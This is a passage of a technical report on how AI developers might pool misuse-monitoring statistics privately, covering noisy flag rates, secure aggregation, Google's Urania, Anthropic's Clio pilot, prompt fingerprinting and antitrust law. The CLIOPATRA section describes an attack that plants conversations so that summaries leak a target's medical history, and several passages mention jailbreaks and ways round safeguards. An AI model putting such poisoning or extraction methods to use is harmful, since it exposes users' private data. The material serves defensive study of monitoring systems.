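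FAST, Fan and Xiong's system for publishing a series of counts such as weekly influenza cases, adds Laplace noise to each count and then runs a Kalman filter that models the true count as a random walk. The filter treats the Laplace noise as Gaussian, and Fan and Xiong show that the best measurement variance to assume is proportional to the true variance of the noise. They also test a particle filter, which represents the possible true counts by 1,000 weighted guesses and so doesn't need the Gaussian approximation.

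Filtering can produce a useful estimate from reports that look useless on their own. The noise of 93 flags that protects a daily user for a year gives A's daily flag rate a variance of 87. If the true rate drifts with variance 1 per week, the variance of a Kalman filter's estimate settles at 3.5, an error of about 1.9 on a rate of 10. Without the noise, it would settle at 0.31. The noise again makes the estimate slow to respond, because the gain is only 4% per day. If the true rate suddenly doubled, the estimate would take 17 days to move halfway to the new rate.

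FAST also saves budget by measuring less often. If it takes M measurements in a year, each gets 1/M of the total budget, and the filter predicts the values for the days in between. FAST measures more often when its predictions have been poor. These decisions depend only on noisy values, so they reveal nothing extra. But after the last permitted measurement, FAST can only predict. Unless a safety monitor kept some budget in reserve, it could use up the budget during an attack in March and take no new measurements for the rest of the year.

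Continual counters are another way to reduce noise in running totals, such as all cases of a rare failure since a model's release. Fan and Xiong mention counters by Dwork and by Chan, which protect a single event, not everything a user does. The standard design adds noise to blocks of periods instead of to each total. The blocks cover single hours, pairs of hours, groups of four, and so on. The total after 13 hours is the sum of a block of eight, a block of four and a single hour, so it contains three noise terms instead of 13.

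Each event appears in one block of every size, so the privacy budget has to be split among the block sizes. With hourly updates for a year and ε = 1, there are 14 sizes, and the noise in each block has variance 2 × 14², or 392. No total needs more than 13 blocks, so the variance of a total never exceeds 5,096. Adding up 8,760 separately noised hours would give a variance of 17,520. With daily updates, the variance from simple addition reaches only 730 after a year, while the block method's can reach 1,296. Developers that exchange daily or weekly counts would therefore gain nothing from the block method in the first year.

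### Adding the noise once

If developers don't trust the fusion node with their summaries, each developer has to add enough noise to protect its own. With N equal developers, the total contains N times the noise it needs. Secure aggregation avoids this because nobody sees the individual summaries, so only the total needs protection.

If the total needs Gaussian noise of variance σ², each of N developers can add Gaussian noise of variance σ²/N to its figure before masking it. But each developer can subtract its own noise from the total, so to protect against one curious participant, each should add noise of variance σ²/(N − 1). With three developers, each would add half of the required variance. Protected hardware could instead add up the exact figures and apply the full noise itself, so that no developer knows any part of it.

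The saving matters a lot when the protected unit is a developer. Suppose each developer flags about 100 of 100,000 conversations a day and all measure the same underlying rate. The table shows the variance of the pooled flag rate when the noise hides a 50-flag change in any one developer's count. In the last column, protected hardware adds the noise. A developer using only its own exact count has a variance of 1.

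| Developers | No noise | Each adds its own noise | Noise added once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 17 | 5.9 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 2.6 | 0.18 |

If noise is added once, eight developers are enough for the pooled rate to be more accurate than one developer's own count. If each developer added its own noise, they would need 52. Both figures are for a single day. To hide a persistent difference of 50 flags for a year, with δ of one in a million, they would need more than 460 developers even if the noise were added once.

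A small group of developers can protect users' privacy and still benefit from pooling. To protect a user with 20 conversations in a day, three developers can add noise of variance 800 once to their total. This gives a pooled variance of 1.2, compared with 3 if each developer adds its own noise. With four developers, adding the noise once gives 0.75, which is better than working alone. The guarantee is weaker for people who use several services, because someone with 20 conversations at each of three developers can change the total by 60 flags. Noise designed for 20 gives that person ε = 3 instead of 1.

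### Google's private summaries of chatbot use

Since pooled counts can't reveal new kinds of misuse, developers also need summaries of what people are doing. Anthropic's Clio produces such summaries but relies on a language model to leave out private details, which gives no mathematical guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, present a Google system that does. It works in four steps:

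1. The system converts each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a differentially private algorithm finds the centres of groups of similar conversations.
2. It adds noise to the size of each group and drops groups that appear too small.
3. A language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list. The system counts the keywords in each group, adds noise and keeps the most common ones.
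4. A language model writes a summary of each group from those keywords alone.

The last step never uses the conversations, so it can't weaken the guarantee, by the post-processing property of differential privacy. The limit of five keywords fixes the sensitivity of the counts.

The researchers tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared its summaries with those of a simplified, non-private version of Clio. Their strictest setting had a total privacy budget of 5, with 2 for the groups and 1 each for the keyword counts, the group sizes and building the keyword list. The loosest had a total of 17, which allows one record to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 24 million.

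| Setting | Total budget | Share of topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the loosest privacy setting to 300 at the strictest, because the private clustering algorithm found fewer usable centres under a tight privacy budget and some centres attracted no conversations. Liu, Cohen and colleagues couldn't determine which topics disappeared, but small groups are the hardest to preserve because a few conversations look much like noise. Small groups are also the ones safety monitoring most needs to keep, since a new kind of attack starts as a small group.

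A language model acting as judge preferred the private summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons. This isn't strong evidence of quality, because both kinds of summary averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the judge rated them separately. The comparisons also don't cover the missing topics.

Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, report an attack that tried to tell whether a particular sensitive conversation was in the data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, the attack scored 0.53 against Urania, their private framework, and 0.58 against the non-private version. The attack was weak against both, so the experiment shows only a small practical benefit. The main reason to use Urania is its differential privacy guarantee, which also covers stronger, untried attacks.

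Google has since used Urania on real traffic. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) studies 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. It sorts the conversations into about 800 groups and measures how often features such as requests to remove an object appear in each group. The total privacy budget for all the published statistics was at most 0.04, far stricter than in the original tests.

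Such a small budget is easier to meet with a large random sample. If the researchers had sampled 1% of conversations, for example, a budget of 0.04 for the whole population would have let them use a budget of about 1.6 on the sample. The study also mostly reports common features of large groups, and it excludes groups with fewer than 50 conversations. Even so, the noise ruled out precise comparisons of some measures, such as the share of adjectives in prompts.

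The methods in both studies protect each conversation separately, rather than all of a user's conversations together. Liu, Cohen and colleagues describe user-level protection as an open problem, and also how to update the summaries as new conversations arrive. AI developers would need both for a continuous feed. They would need user-level protection because a person who attacks a model usually does so in more than one conversation.

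## What developers share today

The safety information that AI developers exchange consists of descriptions of attacks, weaknesses and incidents. None of their public arrangements includes a regularly updated number, such as a weekly flag rate, and there is no known published trial of federated filtering between developers. The closest evidence comes from systems that look for the same attack in several places and from Anthropic's release of usage statistics to outside researchers.

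### Existing and planned exchanges

The most developed arrangement belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds: weaknesses in models (such as jailbreaks), threats (such as attackers and their methods) and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they receive only for certain safety purposes, including better detection of misuse.

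According to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum plans to try the exchange with other frontier companies next. It would be an obvious host for a fusion node because it already has a legal and technical system for confidential exchange. The existing agreement might cover a rate of jailbreak attempts, but probably not a rate of unsafe replies about self-harm.

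OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also work together directly. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in September that this work had been going on for several weeks. Kitson mentions no exchange of monitoring data. The three companies reportedly plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Flag rates lack shared definitions, and common reporting rules would be a step towards them. A certified auditor could also check a developer's counts against its logs.

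Muncaster (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that a larger group, of more than 120 technology organisations, published a plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange in August. The exchange would collect confidential reports of security incidents and near misses, notify affected organisations, and turn the findings into tests, detection rules and guidance.

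Legally required reports go one way, from a developer to a government body, after an incident serious enough to meet a legal definition. The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary channels are better for less serious events and early warnings, which would include a flag rate.

| Arrangement | Who receives the information | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies | Jailbreaks, threats, dangerous capabilities | Continuously |
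| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Not yet announced | Incident reports under common rules | After an incident |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (proposed) | The exchange and affected organisations | Reports of incidents and near misses | After an incident |
| Reports required by law | A government body | Notice of a qualifying incident | After an incident |

### Fingerprints of suspicious prompts

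A rise in a fused flag rate doesn't show whether the same attack caused it at every developer. To find that out, the developers have to compare the attacks themselves. Microsoft researchers designed a way to do this between services of one company, which often can't share users' prompts even with each other because of privacy rules. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, describe the steps:

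1. When a service flags a prompt, BinaryShield replaces names, account numbers and other personal details with placeholders.
2. An embedding model converts the text into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Reworded versions of a prompt get similar lists.
3. BinaryShield reduces each number to one bit, 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise.
4. It flips each bit at random with probability 1/(e^α + 1), where a smaller α means more noise.
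5. The other services receive this fingerprint and count how many bits differ from the fingerprints of prompts in their own logs.

Matching can work even with a lot of noise. With 1,000-bit fingerprints and α = 1, each bit flips with probability 27%, so two noisy fingerprints of the same prompt differ in about 393 bits. If the original fingerprints of unrelated prompts differ in half their bits, the noisy versions differ in about 500. Both counts typically vary by only about 16 bits, so a service can easily tell the two cases apart.

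In tests, BinaryShield had an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.77 for SimHash, an older kind of fingerprint. F1 combines the share of reported matches that are correct with the share of real matches found, and a perfect score is 1. Gill and colleagues report that in a test at the scale of a large company, BinaryShield linked related threats with 79.2% accuracy, 93% of the accuracy without privacy protection.

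The privacy guarantee is weaker than it may look because α limits the leakage of each bit separately. Two unrelated prompts that differ in 500 bits are protected only by a total budget of 500α, and the previous section described a budget of 20 as very weak. A recipient can also test a guess by fingerprinting a prompt and looking for a match, which is how the system is meant to work. That may be acceptable between two Microsoft services, but it would also let a company check whether a particular prompt had appeared in a rival's flagged traffic. Rivals would also have to agree on one embedding model.

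### Indicators seen by several companies

Over-threshold set intersection finds items that appear on at least t participants' lists, without revealing the other items. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) uses it to find internet addresses that contact several institutions within a short time. Earlier research found that treating such addresses as malicious caught 95% of attacks on multiple institutions.

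The method uses the same kind of secret sharing that repairs a masked total when a developer drops out. Suppose the threshold is two. The participants share a secret key that turns each address into a number c, and participant i sends i·c to a central collector. If c is 7, participant 1 sends 7 and participant 2 sends 14. The collector doubles participant 1's number, subtracts participant 2's, and gets 0, so the addresses match. If participant 2 had a different address with c = 5, it would send 10 and the collector would get 4. Without the key, the collector can't work back from these numbers to the addresses. Higher thresholds replace the line i·c with curves that take more points to identify.

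Arpaci and colleagues tested the protocol on real network logs from CANARIE, which connects Canadian universities and research institutes to the internet. The protocol took 170 seconds for 33 institutions with up to 144,045 addresses each, while the best earlier method would have needed several days. Institutions in CANARIE's intrusion detection programme currently send readable logs to a central collector.

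AI developers could use the protocol to compare the network addresses or account identifiers behind their flagged conversations. A match would reveal an attacker who spreads attempts over several companies, even if each company's flag rate barely changes. The protocol finds only exact matches, so it would miss a reworded prompt that BinaryShield might catch. The protocol also depends on participants submitting their real lists. If the threshold for a match is two lists, a developer could add someone's address to its own list and learn from a match that another developer had flagged that person.

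### Evaluators inside a company

A developer could also give outside evaluators access to its raw logs. They could then check whether the sample was random, read the flagged conversations and measure the classifier's errors. This would close the gap that attested code leaves, but people outside the company would be reading private conversations.

An evaluator who worked at several developers could also tell whether their rates measured the same thing. The evaluator would hold confidential information about competing companies, much like the fusion node in the plain scheme, so developers would need strict limits on what the evaluator could report.

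| Method | What leaves the company | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fused flag rate | Two numbers a week | Has the shared rate changed? |
| BinaryShield | A noisy fingerprint of each suspicious prompt | Has a similar attack reached another service? |
| Over-threshold intersection | A coded number for each indicator | Have several companies seen the same attacker? |
| Outside evaluator | The evaluator's findings | Is the reported rate correct, and what caused it? |

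### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

Anthropic has tested a more limited form of outside access, in which researchers choose the questions but never see the conversations. The test used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers the same questions about each one. The system counts the answers to multiple-choice questions, sorts open-ended answers into clusters and writes a short description of each. It drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.

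In 2026, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, each used the system to study about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes further precautions. The samples excluded API traffic and customers on Team and Enterprise plans. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final versions. Staff read every cluster description before releasing it, and altered or withheld 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters in each study, for instance where a description explained how users had got around Anthropic's safeguards.

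Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive. Some questions that had worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, and nobody could read the conversations to find the mistake. A shared test set for misuse classifiers could fail in the same way. Reviewing two numbers a week would take less work than reviewing hundreds of descriptions, but a recipient would find it just as hard to work out why a number was wrong.

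Anthropic also commissioned a privacy audit from the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The auditors received the clusters that Anthropic planned to publish, a document describing the attacks the system should withstand, and $1,000 of Claude credits. In two weeks they failed to identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

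### The CLIOPATRA attack

The audit tested what someone could learn from finished clusters. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) studied an attacker who adds conversations before the analysis begins. They ran their own copy of Clio on real conversations from WildChat, with synthetic medical chats as the targets. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom. The attack extracted the target's medical history from the published summaries in up to 65% of cases, and almost all of its confident answers were correct. It succeeded less often when the system analysed more conversations, but its answers remained reliable. Automated checks by a language model failed to catch major leaks.

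Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic. They say the company acknowledged the general risk, questioned whether the attack was feasible, and said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter access to the system. The researchers doubt these measures are enough without a formal guarantee.

Anthropic considers planting the conversations possible but far too difficult for what an attacker would gain. It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to survive random sampling, end up in the right cluster and get past reviewers. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. They also cite claims that malicious actors already send AI services very large numbers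 of conversations.

Random sampling is Anthropic's strongest argument. In the experiment, the target's chat was always in the data. If Anthropic sampled 1% of its traffic, the target's chat would have a 1% chance of being included, so a 65% success rate would fall to at most 0.65%. The attacker would also have to plant about 100 times as many conversations. But the audit can't settle the dispute, because the auditors couldn't plant any conversations before Anthropic drew the samples.

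### What carries over to numerical summaries

The most direct leak in these systems requires text, because counts and averages can't reveal a string word for word, as Mehta (2026) points out in *CanaryBench*. Mehta planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other distinctive strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the summaries quoted examples, 50 of the 52 clusters with planted strings (96.2%) revealed at least one. Only 2.8% of the individual planted strings leaked, because each summary quoted only a few conversations. The leaks stopped when Mehta removed clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and deleted text that looked like personal details. However, the deletion rules included patterns for the planted strings, so this result is little evidence that the rules would catch details in an unexpected form.

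CLIOPATRA also depends on text, since it makes a language model write private details into a summary. A planted conversation might also fool the classifier behind a flag rate, but it can change the count by only one, and a little noise can hide that change. There is no similar limit on how much one conversation can change a written summary.

One risk that applies just as much to numbers is that a reader can work out a hidden count from the others. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29% showed medium frustration, so the remaining one must have shown high frustration. Anthropic treats this as a privacy harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person, group or organisation. The same subtraction works on a table of flag rates if a developer publishes the total and leaves out one small category.

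Planting conversations is easier with a weekly feed than with Anthropic's studies. The participants know in advance what the classifier looks for and when each reporting period starts, so only random sampling and any added noise hinder an attacker. Anthropic's assessment also relies on each study having its own sample and time window, and the company says it would reconsider if it ran studies that follow usage over time, as a weekly feed does. If someone has one sensitive conversation a week and the developer samples 1% of its traffic, there is a 41% chance that at least one of those conversations will be sampled within a year.

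### Competition law

The precisions can reveal how much traffic each developer has, although exchanging flag rates is not the same as fixing prices. US authorities have taken action against exchanges of sensitive business data. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, cites the Justice Department's recent settlement with Agri Stats, which collected data from meat producers. The department alleged that the company's reports had helped the producers raise prices and reduce output.

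The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have also withdrawn a 1993 health care policy that companies in other industries used as a guide. It described surveys of prices and wages that the agencies would not normally challenge. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each figure had to combine at least five contributors, none with more than 25% of the total. The weekly exchange between A, B and C would have failed all the numerical conditions, because its data is too recent, it has only three contributors, and A supplies 52% of the conversations. Five developers with equal samples would meet the conditions on contributors and shares, but waiting three months would make the feed useless for detecting a new attack.

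Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange jailbreaks under rules designed to comply with antitrust law. But Just Security reports that fear of antitrust law has limited cooperation on the risks of AI models. The legal uncertainty is greater for flag rates, because they can reveal commercial information that a jailbreak doesn't. The FTC and the Justice Department have asked for comments on possible new guidance for cooperation between competitors, including on data sharing.

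A bill in Congress would remove part of this uncertainty. Companies can already legally share information about cyber threats, but no comparable framework covers AI-specific risks, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026). *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026) explains that the bill would let companies share information about threats such as adversaries stealing American models or turning them into weapons. Companies would have to prove that they had stayed within the exemption, and notify the Justice Department before any coordinated action. The bill might cover the rate of attempts to get help with biological weapons, but almost certainly wouldn't cover rates of harassment or emotional dependence.

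The bill's prospects are unclear. Kitson reported in mid-September that the proposal was said to be part of a defence bill, but that Congress was unlikely to pass AI legislation that year. A day later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured the exemption earlier in the year, before further negotiations.

AI companies have also asked for a much broader exemption that would let them slow down development together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration rejected this as an attempt to keep out competitors. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts asked about coordinated rollouts of new AI capabilities also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities. Several suggested business review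 letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a specific plan. Developers that wanted to pool flag rates could request such a letter. Using equal samples and secure aggregation would strengthen their case, because the exchange would then reveal less about each company's business.

### Data protection law

European data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a developer has to judge whether its summaries qualify. Anthropic assesses its releases against three criteria from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board. The data must contain no combination of attributes unique to one person. Nobody should be able to match the data with other information about the same person, or use it to draw a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual.

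A single flag rate from 100,000 conversations should meet these criteria easily, but a corrected rate might not, as the earlier deletion example showed. Anyone who knew whose deletion request had caused the correction could compare the original and corrected rates and learn something about that person. Developers could avoid this by never revising a week's rate after publishing it, or by adding enough noise to protect each user.

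Matching attackers across companies is harder to justify, because it uses information about individuals. Arpaci and colleagues note that privacy laws in the European Union, Canada and California treat internet addresses as personal information. These laws make exceptions for cybersecurity only where sharing is strictly necessary. Companies can more easily argue that sharing is necessary if they use a protocol that reveals only the matches than if they send complete logs.

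### The penalty for measuring well

A developer may also worry that a high flag rate will be used against it. This risk is greatest for the developers that look hardest for problems, because they flag more. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage.

In the earlier example, two classifiers reported 7 and 14 flags per 10,000 for the same true rate. A developer that switched from the less sensitive classifier to the other would double its published flag rate even though its users and model hadn't changed, and a competitor that kept the less sensitive one would appear twice as safe.

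Developers could reduce this penalty by sharing only changes from their own baselines, or rates corrected for classifier errors. They could also restrict how participants use the figures, as the Forum's agreement does. The Forum recommends that voluntary sharing not trigger a duty to report to regulators, since that would lead companies to share less. But a private agreement can't stop a court from demanding records. Judges ordered OpenAI, for example, to hand over millions of chat logs. A fusion node that kept every developer's weekly summaries would be a convenient place to look for evidence, but secure aggregation would limit what it holds to the totals.

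Anthropic's pilot shows that a developer will sometimes accept unflattering results. The company shared most of the clusters that described misuse of Claude and agreed to let the researchers publish inconvenient findings. But no other developer published comparable figures, so nobody could use the results to rank Anthropic against its competitors.
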